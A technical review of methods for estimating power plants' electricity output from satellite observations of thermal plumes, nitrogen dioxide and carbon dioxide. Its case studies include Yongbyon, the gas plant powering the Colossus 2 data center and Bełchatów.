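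Estimating output from a thermal plume is hard because many other things affect the plume. Faulkner (2021) lists discharge speed, sea currents, wind and tides alongside the plant's capacity. Garrett shows two MTI images of Pilgrim, one with the plume running straight out to sea and the other with a current carrying it along the shore past the intake. His simulations reproduced both patterns, but he used them to study how well the cooling system worked, not to estimate the reactor's power. The sun also warms shallow water unevenly, and an analyst has to separate that warming from the plant's heat.

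Even telling whether these plants are on or off has proved difficult. In their 2020 tests, Couture and colleagues trained separate models for 36 coal plants that return their cooling water to a natural body of water. The best scored 0.63 on both Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images, where 0.5 means no skill. For plants with cooling towers, the scores were 0.81 on Sentinel-2 and 0.76 on Landsat 8. Part of the gap may come from having fewer plants to train on, 36 compared with 127 with towers.

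### Cooling lakes

A plant that has its own cooling lake is a better subject, because the warm water can't drift away. Over a long enough period, the lake's surface has to lose all the heat that the plant puts in, plus what it absorbs from the sun:

heat from the plant = heat lost from the surface − sunlight absorbed + increase in heat stored in the lake

Engineers can use the water and air temperatures, the humidity and the wind speed to calculate how much heat cooling water loses. *Dissipation of the reactor heat at the Savannah River Plant* describes one formula for this, the Langhaar equation, which the operators of a US nuclear weapons site applied to their cooling water.

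Subtracting the heat added by sunlight magnifies any percentage error in the lake's estimated heat loss. Comanche Peak's lake covers 13.3 square kilometers, so the plant adds about 340 watts per square meter at full power. Suppose the sun adds another 200, so the lake loses 540 in total. If the analyst overestimates that total by 10% because the wind was weaker than the nearest weather station reported, the estimate of the plant's heat will be about 720 MW too high, equivalent to 380 MW of electricity.

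Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has done much of the research in this field, tried to estimate heat loss without needing accurate temperatures. As water loses heat, its surface develops a pattern of warm rising patches and cool sinking ones. Laboratory experiments had shown that the contrast in this pattern, measured as the standard deviation of temperature across an image, increases in proportion to the heat loss. In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues looked for the same relationship at Comanche Peak and at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, using a thermal camera on a boat's mast 6 meters above the water.

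Wind changes the size of the patches, and correcting for it raised the correlation between contrast and heat loss at Robinson from 0.58 to 0.89. The team had tuned the correction on the Robinson data, so Comanche Peak is the fairer test, and the correlation there was 0.77. The team calculated the heat loss from weather and water measurements taken beside the boat and did not compare contrast with the plants' actual output.

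The method is unlikely to work from orbit. The patches are so small that their contrast fades as the camera moves away. The team's fitted curve implies that the contrast falls by more than half between 6 and 150 meters. A 20-meter satellite pixel would average out nearly all of it. Natural oils on the water also smooth the pattern, and foam from breaking waves creates false cold spots.

A satellite could see the signal from a frozen lake much more easily. In the winter of 2008–2009, researchers from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) photographed the cooling lake of a gas plant in Midland, Michigan, from aircraft and a nearby rooftop. The plant usually puts 200 to 500 MW of heat into the lake, enough to keep part of it free of ice. The researchers aimed to monitor energy production at power plants in "some foreign countries", according to RIT's *Scientists peer through frozen ‘cooling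 lake’ to gauge energy production*.

Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio, in *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, simulated the lake using the plant's actual heat output and the local weather. The better version of the model explained 85% of the variation in measured ice cover. They then changed the heat output and recalculated the average ice cover for the winter:

| Heat entering the lake, compared with the actual amount | Average ice cover |
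|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 75% |
| Actual | 56% |
| Double | 20% |
| Triple | 6% |

Near the plant's actual heat output, a 10% change in heat changes the average ice cover by about 4 percentage points. That is a strong response, and an analyst could use the table in reverse to estimate heat from ice cover. But the model has errors. RIT's measurements averaged 64% ice cover, while simulations for the same days gave 60% to 70%, depending on the assumed snow depth and the formula for radiation from the sky. This 10-point spread corresponds to more than a quarter of the plant's heat output.

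The method also works only for seasonal averages. In February 2009, ice cover rose from about 5% to 91% in eight days, probably mostly because of the weather. The model also used the true heat output as an input, so the results show that ice responds to power, but not how accurately someone who didn't know the power could estimate it.

### Cooling towers

Most of the heat in a wet cooling tower leaves as water vapor, so the air coming out may be hardly warmer than the air going in. A tower that is working normally can therefore look cold in a thermal image. At one tower at the Savannah River Site, the exhaust averaged 1.2°C cooler than the outside air when the fan was running, even though the tower was cooling its water by 3.6°C.

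Aleman and Garrett's software, developed for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, simulates the inside of the cooling tower. The user enters the weather, the tower's dimensions, the flow of water and air, and the exhaust temperature from a thermal image. The software starts with an assumed temperature for the incoming water, calculates the resulting exhaust temperature, and adjusts the assumed value until the calculated exhaust temperature matches the one from the image. It can then calculate how much heat the water lost.

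The simulation was tested against sensors in and around the towers. In the F-Area tower with the fan running, the water cooled by 3.18°C on average, and the model gave 3.17°C, with an RMSE of 0.75°C. At a constant water flow, that RMSE is an error of about 24% in the heat estimate. In the H-Area tower the RMSE was similar, but the model's average was 16% too low, which more measurements would not have fixed. With the fans off, errors at the two towers were 65% to 90% of the average cooling, so an analyst has to know whether the fans are on.

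Reading the temperature from a satellite adds further error. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) found that a tower's apparent temperature can need correcting by about 1 to 9°C to account for the tower's shape and materials, the vapor plume and the atmosphere. Resolution is a bigger problem. The gas plant that Sobecki and colleagues studied has a tower with twelve fan openings, each 10 meters across, which together would fill less than a tenth of one Landsat thermal pixel.

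Sobecki and colleagues tested their estimates against a tower's measured heat output, though they used ordinary cameras. Eight cameras around the tower photographed its vapor plume, and software reconstructed the plume's volume. The team then raised the heat output in a plume model until the simulated plume was as large as the real one. Across 289 plumes, the estimates averaged 343 MW of heat, 9% below the measured 378 MW. Individual estimates were off by an average of 103 MW, or 27%.

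Averaging 50 estimates reduced the error to 4.5%, but the result depended on the choice of weather data. The model's estimates averaged 98% of the measured power with data from the region's six urban and military weather stations, but 79% with data from the five rural ones. The team doesn't know why, and without the plant's own measurements it would have had little basis for choosing between the two sets of stations. An error of 1°C in the gap between air temperature and dew point changes the estimated power by 17%.

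Natural draft towers are larger and easier to see. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) describes ground-based measurements at a nuclear plant in Georgia while one of its reactors was shutting down. Infrared cameras clearly recorded the plume's temperature changing as the power fell. Simulations matched large plumes in steady weather but gave temperatures several degrees too low for smaller plumes.

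### Watching reactors at Yongbyon

Independent analysts have used satellite heat measurements most publicly at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Its older reactor, with a nominal output of 5 MW of electricity, and its newer light water reactor both discharge warm water into the Kuryong River. In published work, analysts use the measurements to judge whether the reactors are running, but rarely to estimate their output.

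38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2017) describes a January 2017 image that showed a strip of open water below the older reactor's outlet on a mostly frozen river. The reactor was therefore very likely on, but the analysts considered it impossible to estimate its power without knowing the water's temperature rise or flow. Thermal images of the buildings can be even less specific. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) concluded from such images that during 2015 the reactor had run intermittently at low power or not at all.

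*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies' Beyond Parallel project, compared 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other sources' reports on the reactors to check how often heat correctly showed whether they were running. The images showed no strong heat signal when the reactors were off. But in seven of the months examined, the signal was weak even though at least one reactor was running, and in some other months no signal could be distinguished.

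The lack of false alarms is limited evidence that the method is reliable, because the study discusses only about three interruptions at the older reactor. The comparison data are also uncertain. They come from a UN panel, interviews and other analysts' satellite images, not from the operator. A report of a stoppage "in mid-month" may not show whether the reactor was off on the day of the image.

Yongbyon is a hard test for Landsat, however. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) gives the light water reactor's nominal thermal power as 100 MW. A reactor that generates 1 GW of electricity produces about 30 times that much heat. The two Yongbyon reactors are also so close together that Landsat images can't show which one is warming the river, and 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) warns that wind can carry heated air from one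 over the other. Finer images help distinguish the two. SatVu's *Use case*, again the company's own account, describes little heat at the site on October 28, 2023, and warm water at both outlets on December 6.

An operator can also hide some of the heat. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that the older reactor's building has been colder than its surroundings since a renovation in 2025, possibly because of insulation, while warm water still enters the river. Insulation doesn't remove the heat, so the outfall is a better place to look for it than the roof.

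### Turning on and off into terawatt-hours

Knowing when a large nuclear plant is on may be enough for a useful estimate of its output, because most reactors run close to full power between refueling stops. If Landsat images a 1 GW reactor every eight days and cloud spoils 60% of the images, a usable one arrives every 20 days on average. At that spacing, if two usable images in a row show the reactor off and the ones before and after show it on, the outage lasted between 20 and 60 days.

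An analyst who assumes the reactor was offline for 40 days gets 325 days of operation, or 7.8 TWh. The dates could be wrong by up to 20 days in total, which is 0.48 TWh. If the reactor averaged 95% of full power while it was running, that adds 0.39 TWh of error. Even if both errors are in the same direction, they total 0.87 TWh, about half the plume models' RMSE of 1.75 TWh, although that RMSE covers plants of many sizes.

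This example assumes that the analyst reads every image correctly and knows the reactor's capacity. It also leaves out short stoppages. A ten-day shutdown between two usable images would go unnoticed and add 0.24 TWh to the error. The estimate would be much worse in a country such as France, where operators routinely turn reactors down when demand is low or solar output is high. A reactor at 60% of full power still warms the water, and an analyst who can only tell whether it is on or off would count it as running at 100%.

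## Estimating output from nitrogen dioxide

At plants that burn coal, oil or gas, analysts can use nitrogen dioxide (NO2) to estimate an emission rate in kilograms per hour, whereas thermal images mostly show only whether a plant is on. For large, isolated plants, researchers can estimate emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) fairly well. Estimating electricity output from those emissions is harder, because one plant can emit twenty times as much NOx as another for the same output.

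### From reflected sunlight to a column

NO2 absorbs blue and violet light in a distinctive pattern, more at some wavelengths than at others. A satellite's spectrometer records sunlight returning from the ground and the air, and software measures how strongly the pattern appears in it. Haze and the color of the ground also change the spectrum, but smoothly, so the software can separate their effects from the fine detail that NO2 produces. The result is the slant column, the amount of NO2 along the light's path down through the atmosphere and back up to the satellite.

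Some of that NO2 is in the stratosphere, far above any power plant, so analysts subtract it. They then divide by an air mass factor, which corrects for the slanted path and for the instrument's sensitivity at different heights:

column = (slant column − stratospheric part) ÷ air mass factor

The air mass factor can cause large errors near power plants. Much of the light scatters back to space before it reaches the lowest air, so a satellite is less sensitive to NO2 near the ground, and the analyst has to assume how the gas is distributed with height. For TROPOMI, a European instrument that measures NO2 worldwide, the standard vertical profile comes from a global model with grid cells of one degree, or roughly 100 kilometers. The model spreads a plume a few kilometers wide over the whole cell, so it has too little NO2 near the ground and the calculated column is too low. Kuhlmann, Koene and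 colleagues (2026), in *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants*, added the plume to the assumed profile and recalculated, which in one example raised the columns at the plume's center by 30% to 40%.

NO2 plumes stand out because the gas doesn't last long. Detailed simulations of Bełchatów and of Jänschwalde, a German coal plant, gave NOx a lifetime of 1 to 5 hours, averaging about 2.5. In a wind of 5 meters per second, the plume travels 45 kilometers in 2.5 hours and loses 63% of its NOx on the way. But this rapid decay also means an analyst has to work out how much NOx disappeared before the satellite measured the plume.

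### From a column to an emission rate

Analysts first subtract the background NO2 to find what the plant added. For a remote plant, they can use the average NO2 column upwind as the background. In a city, traffic and factories also add NO2 downwind, so analysts need a better estimate of the background, such as a map from before the plant opened.

A weak plume may be invisible in a single image, and simply averaging images doesn't help much because the wind carries the plume in a different direction each day. Analysts therefore rotate each image around the plant so the wind points the same way in all of them. When they average the rotated images, the plume builds up along one line, while random noise shrinks and other sources blur.

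The next step is to add up the NO2 along a line across the plume. This gives the line density, the mass of NO2 in each meter of the plume's length. Multiplying it by the wind speed gives the mass of NO2 that crosses the line each second, which is the cross-sectional flux. Two corrections convert this to the NOx leaving the stack:

NOx emission rate = line density × wind speed × f ÷ D

D = exp[−distance ÷ (wind speed × lifetime)]

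The factor f is the ratio of NOx to NO2 in the plume, and D is the fraction of the NOx that remains after travelling from the stack. f is large close to the stack because most of the NOx is still nitric oxide, and f falls as more of the nitric oxide turns into NO2.

Suppose a plume contains 25 grams of NO2 per meter, 15 kilometers downwind of a plant, in a wind of 5 meters per second. The flux is 125 grams per second, or 450 kilograms per hour. The gas has been traveling for 50 minutes. With a lifetime of 2.5 hours, D is 0.72, and a formula fitted to the Jänschwalde simulations gives an f of 1.57. The emission rate is then about 980 kilograms of NOx per hour. Using values from a coarse global model, a lifetime of about 5 hours and an f of 1.4, would give only 740 kilograms per hour.

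Errors in wind speed partly cancel in this formula, because a slower wind reduces the flux but gives the gas more time to decay. But at low wind speeds, the corrections become too large to trust. Kuhlmann and colleagues discarded estimates made in winds below 2 meters per second, where the combined correction factor could exceed three.

### Finding sources without a list of plants

The method above starts from a known location. The flux-divergence method can find sources by itself, which is useful to an analyst who suspects that a country's list of plants is incomplete. It divides the map into small cells and asks how much more NOx the wind carries out of each cell than into it. Any excess must come from a source inside the cell, after allowing for chemical loss:

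emissions = divergence of (column × wind) + column ÷ lifetime

Analysts first scale the NO2 column to NOx. Divergence is the net outflow per unit of area, calculated from the differences in flux between neighboring cells. Analysts calculate the fluxes for each day before averaging, so changes in wind direction don't blur the sources as they would in an average map of NO2.

In *Detecting and quantifying NOx point source emissions*, Beirle, Borger and colleagues used an automated version to find 451 sources worldwide, including power plants, cement works, smelters and small cities. The Global Power Plant Database listed a plant within 5 kilometers of 242 of them. The other 209 may be unlisted power plants or other sources such as smelters, whose NOx looks the same. The locations were accurate, but the first version's emission estimates were too low by a factor of two to eight.

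The method also misses small sources. *Pinpointing nitrogen oxide emissions from space* (2019) gives a detection limit of about 400 kilograms per hour, falling to about 110 in ideal conditions. The method takes differences between neighboring cells, which amplifies noise in the measurements, so it needs many days of data. It is therefore better for finding a plant than for tracking its output from week to week.

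A related method can follow output more closely when a satellite scans the plant every hour. In *Hourly Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Estimated From TEMPO*, Sun, Saju and colleagues (2025) accounted for changes in the amount of NO2 between scans, so they didn't have to assume that the plume was steady. This improved the match with stack monitors at 10 of 14 American power plants. They obtained more than 15,500 hourly estimates in 17 months, but these were about a quarter of the true emissions.

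### How well the estimates match reported emissions

Kuhlmann and colleagues ran the most informative recent test of the cross-sectional method with TROPOMI. They used two sets of chemical corrections to estimate 2021 emissions from six European and twelve American power plants, then compared the estimates with official reports. The "local" set came from the Jänschwalde simulations, and the "global" set came from a coarse model of the whole atmosphere.

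The local corrections gave emissions 58% higher than the global ones. The local estimates also agreed better with the reports, averaging 9% too high when the team counted every large reported source within 30 kilometers, while the global estimates averaged 31% too low. But the local corrections come from simulations of just two days at one plant, and the team needed the reported emissions to show that they were better. In a country without trustworthy reports, an analyst would have two plausible answers 58% apart, and choosing the wrong one would introduce a shared error across all the country's plants.

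Neighboring plants can also distort the estimate. The Hunter plant in Utah stands about 25 kilometers from the Huntington plant. On one TROPOMI overpass their plumes overlapped, and the estimate came out at 36.7 thousand tonnes a year, more than twice the two plants' combined emissions. The error exceeded Huntington's own emissions because the decay correction treated Huntington's fresh NOx as if it had traveled all the way from Hunter, and so added back gas that had never decayed.

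The estimates also have large gaps in winter. Each plant had between 38 and 170 valid overpasses over the year, and only 12% of those in Europe were in winter. In January, only one of the six European plants had a valid estimate, and it was far too high.

A missing estimate can mean that a plant was emitting little. At the Miami Fort plant in Ohio, emissions often fell below the detection limit in summer, and the software discarded those days as invalid. Leaving them out of the plant's average overstates its output. To avoid this, an analyst has to separate days when the satellite had a clear view and detected no plume from days when it had no clear view.

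Changes over time were easier to capture than absolute levels. For four American plants that Kuhlmann and colleagues examined closely, the monthly estimates accounted for 51% to 84% of the variation in reported emissions. At Jänschwalde the figure was only about 30%, mainly because its emissions changed little during the year. All 18 plants were chosen for their high emissions, above 3,000 tonnes a year, so the test doesn't show how the method performs at plants with good pollution controls.

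### From NOx to electricity

Dividing a plant's NOx emission rate by its emission factor gives its output. With an emission factor of 0.9 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour (MWh), the two estimates in the earlier example, 980 and 740 kilograms per hour, correspond to outputs of about 1,090 and 820 megawatts (MW).

Published emission factors are usually averages for a fuel and a country. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Global near-real-time daily emissions of atmospheric pollutants from power plants*, multiplied reported generation by such factors to estimate emissions. According to their figures, Chinese coal plants emitted 11,000 tonnes of NOx a day in 2019, about a third of the world's total from coal power. China produced about half of the world's coal-fired electricity that year, so its plants emitted roughly half as much NOx per MWh as those elsewhere. An analyst who applied the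 average factor for the rest of the world to a typical Chinese plant would therefore underestimate its output by about half.

Emission factors differ much more between individual plants than between national averages. Li and colleagues divide each country's emissions from a given fuel among the plants that burn it, in proportion to capacity, so their plant-level figures don't capture these differences. Two plants in the same country with the same fuel and capacity get the same emissions, even if one has good exhaust treatment and the other has none. An analyst therefore can't use those figures to work out a plant's own emission factor.

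Another option is to measure how much NOx a plant emits for each tonne of CO2. Satellites rarely get a usable measurement of a plant's CO2 plume, but NO2 measurements are far more frequent. If a satellite measures both gases on a few days, an analyst can calculate the plant's own ratio and use it to convert later NOx estimates into CO2. Dividing the CO2 estimate by the CO2 emission factor gives the plant's electricity output.

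Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested this approach with TROPOMI and OCO-2, NASA's CO2 satellite. According to the Aerospace Information Research Institute's *Satellite-Based Method Dramatically Improves Accuracy of Coal-fired Power Plant CO₂ Emissions Estimates* (2025), the average error in annual CO2 emissions at 15 large American coal plants was 13.0%, compared with 45.8% using OCO-2 alone. The 13.0% error equals 1.43 million tonnes of CO2, or about 1.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) at 0.9 tonnes per MWh. The vapor-plume models had a similar error of 1.75 TWh, but that figure is an RMSE and comes from a far more varied group of plants.

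Unlike a published emission factor, the measured ratio cancels out a constant percentage error in the satellite's NOx estimates. Suppose a plant emits 1,000 kilograms of NOx and 1,000 tonnes of CO2 per hour, but the NOx estimates are always 40% too low. The analyst measures 600 kilograms of NOx and calculates a ratio of 0.6 kilograms per tonne. If the NOx estimate later falls to 300 kilograms, dividing by 0.6 correctly gives 500 tonnes of CO2. An error in the original CO2 measurement, however, affects every later estimate for that plant.

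Few plants have the CO2 measurements needed to calculate a ratio. *Monitoring and quantifying CO2 emissions of isolated power plants from space* (Lin, van der A and colleagues, 2023) searched four years of data around 8,660 fossil-fuel plants and found 106 usable CO2 plumes, from 78 plants. It estimated emissions directly from CO2, without a ratio, but still used NO2. The CO2 satellites often saw only a narrow slice of a plume, so where TROPOMI had a clear NO2 image of the whole plume, the team used it to check that the slice came from the plant.

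### The gas plant behind Colossus 2

The first satellite estimate of NOx from an AI data center's power supply shows both how much the method has improved and where it fails. The data center, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, Tennessee, about 1.5 kilometers from the gas plant that powers it in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceXAI, which owns the data center, began running temporary turbines on trailers at the plant in late 2025 and had 69 on site by August 2026. In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Construction was late, so the company kept using the temporary turbines. By late July, only 14 of the 69 had SCR.

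Gauld and colleagues first compared TEMPO's NO2 maps for April to July in different years. Between 2025 and 2026, the average column within 10 kilometers of the plant rose by 50%. The highest column in the area rose by 66%, while average wind speed fell by only about 15%, too little to explain the increase.

However, the size of the increase depends on the baseline year. The peak was higher in 2024, when winds were lighter, than in 2025, and the 2026 peak was only about a third higher than the 2024 peak. The peak's location is stronger evidence. In 2025 it was about 10 kilometers northeast of the plant, over Memphis, and in 2026 it was in the pixel immediately north of the plant.

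To estimate emissions, the team averaged cloud-free scans over two-week periods, rotating them to a common wind direction and leaving out those with winds below 3 meters per second. Memphis's own NO2 made a simple upwind background unreliable, so the team applied the same rotation to scans from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived, and subtracted the result. They scaled this background to match the upwind columns in each new period. The scaling allows for seasonal changes but not for a new source elsewhere in the city, which would look like part of the plant's plume if it lay downwind.

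They then calculated the flux at many distances from the plant and averaged the highest fifth of the results. These values come from the middle of the plume, where much of the nitric oxide has become NO2 but little of the NOx has decayed, so they did not have to choose a NOx lifetime. Averaging the highest 10% or 30% instead changed the final estimates by less than 1%.

The team had tested its method on seven American plants and found that the raw estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so it raised the Colossus 2 average from 489 to 870 kilograms per hour. The factor ranged from 1.44 to 1.89 across the seven plants, and using those extremes would have given about 700 and 920 kilograms per hour.

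The seven test plants were also remote, while the Southaven plant is in an urban area and its trailer-mounted turbines probably release exhaust much closer to the ground than a large plant's stacks do. TEMPO is less sensitive to NO2 near the ground, so Southaven could need a larger correction. Part of the shortfall seems to come from the NO2 data themselves. A later study that Gauld and colleagues cite used a different version of the NO2 columns, and its emissions estimates were about 30% too low, compared with 44% in Gauld and colleagues' test and 75% in Sun and colleagues' test.

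A plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms per hour, and the rate reached about 1,250 ± 235 in August. The average after February was 870 ± 165, roughly 19 times (95% confidence interval 11 to 26) the 47 kilograms per hour implied by the permit. Calibration errors are much too small to explain that gap. This method could not have detected emissions at the permitted level.

### The same plume from very different outputs

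The Colossus 2 measurement is good evidence of pollution but weak evidence of electricity generated. Gauld and colleagues calculated an emission factor of 0.93 kilograms of NOx per MWh for the turbines without SCR by dividing the satellite estimate of 870 kilograms per hour by the turbines' average capacity of 933.5 MW. This assumes that the turbines ran at full power throughout. If they ran at 60% of capacity, their output was 560 MW and their emission factor was 1.55 kilograms per MWh. Dividing the satellite estimate by 0.93 would only return the 933.5 MW capacity, whatever the turbines' actual output.

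SCR creates far more uncertainty. The table below shows how much electricity 870 kilograms of NOx per hour could represent, assuming that the factor is 0.93 without SCR and that SCR removes 95% of the NOx.

| Share of output from turbines with SCR | NOx per MWh (kg) | Output implied by 870 kg per hour (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 940 |
| 13% | 0.82 | 1,070 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 1,780 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 6,450 |
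| 100% | 0.05 | 18,700 |

An analyst who knew that the site had about 1,770 MW of turbines could dismiss the last two rows, because the site couldn't generate 6,450 MW, but that still leaves a wide range. Turbines with SCR made up 13% of the site's capacity in August 2026, or about 230 MW. At full power, they would add only about 11 kilograms of NOx per hour under these assumptions. The measurement's uncertainty was 165 kilograms per hour, so the estimate would be about the same whether those turbines were all on or all off.

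A gas plant with SCR on every turbine is even harder to monitor. At the same assumed rate, it would emit about 47 kilograms per hour while generating 1 gigawatt (GW). It would have to generate more than 2 GW to emit the 110 kilograms per hour that TROPOMI can detect in ideal conditions, and more than 8 GW to reach the usual detection limit of 400 kilograms per hour.

SCR can also make a plant's output appear to change when it hasn't. At Miami Fort, reported NOx emissions were very low from May to October. American limits on NOx are tightest during the summer ozone season, so the plant may have treated its exhaust more thoroughly without generating less. If an operator turned on SCR that removed 95% of the NOx, a satellite analyst could mistake the change for a near-total shutdown. Applying a NOx-to-CO2 ratio measured before the switch would lead to the same error. A new CO2 measurement would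 reveal it, because SCR doesn't reduce CO2.

Gauld and colleagues knew which turbines had SCR because the operator had reported each unit's equipment to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality. Where such records don't exist or can't be trusted, a large NO2 plume still shows that a site is burning a lot of fuel, but it is much harder to infer how much electricity the site generates from a faint plume or none.

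### Which satellites can see which plants

Four instruments provide most of the relevant NO2 measurements, or soon will. TROPOMI is in low orbit, and the others are geostationary.

| Instrument | Launch | Coverage | Timing | Pixel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 2017 | Global | Daily, about 13:30 local time | 3.5 × 5.5 km |
| GEMS | 2020 | East and South Asia | 6 to 10 daytime scans | 7 × 8 km |
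| TEMPO | 2023 | North America | Hourly in daytime | 2 × 4.75 km |
| Sentinel-4 | 2025 | Europe | Hourly in daytime | More than three times coarser than TROPOMI at 45°N |

TROPOMI has the longest record and the best-understood errors. Goldberg (2026) considers TROPOMI's NO2 data better characterized than TEMPO's, but considers TEMPO more useful for morning and late afternoon. TROPOMI passes over when solar power is plentiful and gas plants may be near their lowest output of the day. An hourly instrument such as TEMPO can also record part of the evening increase in their output.

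The extra daytime scans vary in quality. *A comparative analysis of TEMPO NO2 remote sensing* (Nawaz, Huber and colleagues, 2025) found that TEMPO's columns matched surface monitors less well in the early morning, when the instrument is less sensitive to pollution near the ground. Methods for using each hour separately are new. According to Kondragunta (2026), the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had fitted hourly TEMPO plumes by mid-2026 but still planned more tests on American power plants.

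Liu, Chance and colleagues (2026) found in *TEMPO Mission Status* that columns from version 4 of the TEMPO data, released in September 2025, accounted for 85% of the variation in aircraft measurements, up from 73% for version 3. *Top-Down Estimates of U.S. NOx Emissions Using TEMPO and TROPOMI* reports columns 9% to 12.3% lower than ground-based spectrometers measured. This gap is much smaller than the 44% shortfall in Gauld and colleagues' emission estimates, which suggests that most of the error arises inside strong plumes or in converting NO2 to an emission rate.

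GEMS, a South Korean instrument, is the most relevant of the hourly satellites for China, India and North Korea. Its pixels cover about six times the area of TEMPO's, so it is worse at separating neighboring plants. *GEMS Status* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that GEMS columns were too low in summer and too high in winter compared with TROPOMI's, and that false stripes remained in the data. If uncorrected, the seasonal error could make coal plants appear to run harder in winter than they did.

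Sentinel-4 was still in preparation in mid-2026. In June, *Copernicus Sentinel-4* (Veihelmann, 2026) described plans to start validating the first data products in late summer and then release them to the public in stages.

Africa and the Middle East have no hourly satellite coverage, according to the *AC-VC#22 / ACSG Joint Meeting 2026 Summary* (2026) from CEOS, the committee that coordinates space agencies' Earth observation. Most of Russia has none either. For these places, analysts depend mainly on TROPOMI, an instrument on the Sentinel-5P satellite. According to Hummel's *Sentinel-5P Mission Status* (2026), its funding is secured only through the end of 2027, although the satellite could last until about 2033. Sentinel-5, a newer instrument, will add a second daily measurement at 9:30 a.m., but its NO2 pixels are more than 2.5 times coarser than TROPOMI's.

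Landsat and Sentinel-2 can sometimes separate plants that these instruments blur together. They carry ordinary cameras rather than spectrometers, but a dense NO2 plume absorbs enough light to darken their blue bands slightly. *Quantifying NOx point sources with Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite observations* shows plumes from individual power plants in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Most of these scenes have bright ground, which makes the darkening easier to see, and the researchers chose plants already known for strong emissions.

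## Estimating output from carbon dioxide

Exhaust treatment that removes most of a plant's nitrogen oxides doesn't remove its carbon dioxide (CO2), so an accurate CO2 measurement would indicate fuel use almost as well as a fuel meter. But even a very large plant usually raises the CO2 in the air column by less than 1%, which is difficult to separate from the rest of the CO2.

### A faint plume against a large background

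NASA's OCO-2 satellite and OCO-3, a similar instrument on the International Space Station, record reflected sunlight in three narrow wavelength bands. CO2 absorbs light in two of them and oxygen in the third. Oxygen makes up a fixed share of dry air, so its absorption shows how much air the light has crossed. Software combines the three bands to calculate the average CO2 concentration in the column of air, in parts per million (ppm).

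A 1 GW coal plant that emits 900 tonnes of CO2 an hour releases 250 kilograms a second. In a wind of 5 meters per second, each meter of the plume's length contains 50 kilograms. Once the plume is 3 kilometers wide, it adds about 17 grams of CO2 above each square meter of ground, or roughly 1 ppm. The background is about 430 ppm, or nearly 7 kilograms per square meter.

Fuentes Andrade, Buchwitz and colleagues (2024), in *A method for estimating localized CO2 emissions*, also give 1 ppm as typical for a power plant's plume, and the instrument's noise is about as large. Haze and viewing angle distort the readings, adding to the natural variation in the background. Some OCO-3 maps have visible steps between neighboring strips, which the team had to correct.

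An analyst therefore has to estimate what the column would have been without the power plant, usually from the air on either side of the plume. The choice of comparison area can change the emissions estimate a lot. *Tracking CO2 emission reductions from space* (Nassar, Moeini and colleagues, 2022) analyzed an OCO-3 overpass of Bełchatów, the Polish coal plant, on June 18, 2021. It estimated emissions of 101,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day using the air all around the plant, but 87,100 tonnes, 14% less, using only the air to the west.

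### Fitting the plume

Nassar and colleagues fitted a Gaussian plume, which assumes that the gas is densest along the plume's center line and thins out to either side in a bell curve:

column = F ÷ [√(2π) × σ × u] × exp[−½ × (y ÷ σ)²]

σ = a × (x ÷ 1,000 meters)^0.894

F is the emission rate, u is the wind speed, x is the distance downwind and y is the distance from the center line. The plume's width, σ, grows with distance, and grows faster in turbulent air, where a is larger. The team calculated the CO2 columns that OCO-3 would measure if the plant emitted one unit of CO2, then rotated the modeled plume until its direction best matched the image. The emission rate is the factor that scales the modeled plume to match the measured one.

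Real plumes bend and break into clumps, especially when the wind changes. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues avoided assuming a shape by using mass balance, the cross-sectional flux calculation that analysts also use for NO2. They drew lines across the plume every 200 meters, from 5 to 35 kilometers downwind, and averaged the fluxes through them. CO2 doesn't decay in the plume, so the calculation needs no chemical corrections.

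Both methods multiply by wind speed, so an error in the wind produces the same percentage error in the emission rate, without the partial cancellation that occurs with NO2. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues assumed that the wind data could be off by 0.5 meters per second. On April 10, 2020, when the wind at Bełchatów was 3.4 meters per second, that was 15% of the emission rate. On June 20, 2021, the wind was twice as fast, which reduced the error to 7% but also thinned the plume until it was hard to see. Very light winds are also a problem because the gas spreads in all directions. Nassar and colleagues rejected overpasses with winds below 2 meters per second.

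Turbulence adds a further error even when the average wind estimate is right. It makes the CO2 bunch up in some parts of the plume and thin out in others, so the estimated flux depends on where along the plume the analyst measures it. At Bełchatów, the standard deviation of the fluxes within a single image was 27% to 67% of their average. A narrow strip across the plume could easily cover an unrepresentative part of it.

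### Bełchatów from orbit

The first satellite estimates of CO2 from individual power plants came from OCO-2 in 2017. OCO-2 measures a strip at most 10 kilometers wide, so it had to pass close to a plant while the wind carried the plume across the strip. On March 28, 2017, it passed about 3 kilometers downwind of the Bełchatów plant, and 24 of its pixels fell in the plume. Nassar and colleagues estimated that the plant emitted 98,200 tonnes of CO2 a day, with an uncertainty of 11,900 tonnes.

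The estimate was within 5% of the plant's average daily emissions for the year. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because Bełchatów was generating 4,755 MW at the time, well above its annual average. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues calculated an emission factor of 1.18 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh) from the plant's reported emissions and net generation in 2018. At that rate, 4,755 MW corresponds to about 135,000 tonnes a day, so the satellite estimate would be 27% too low.

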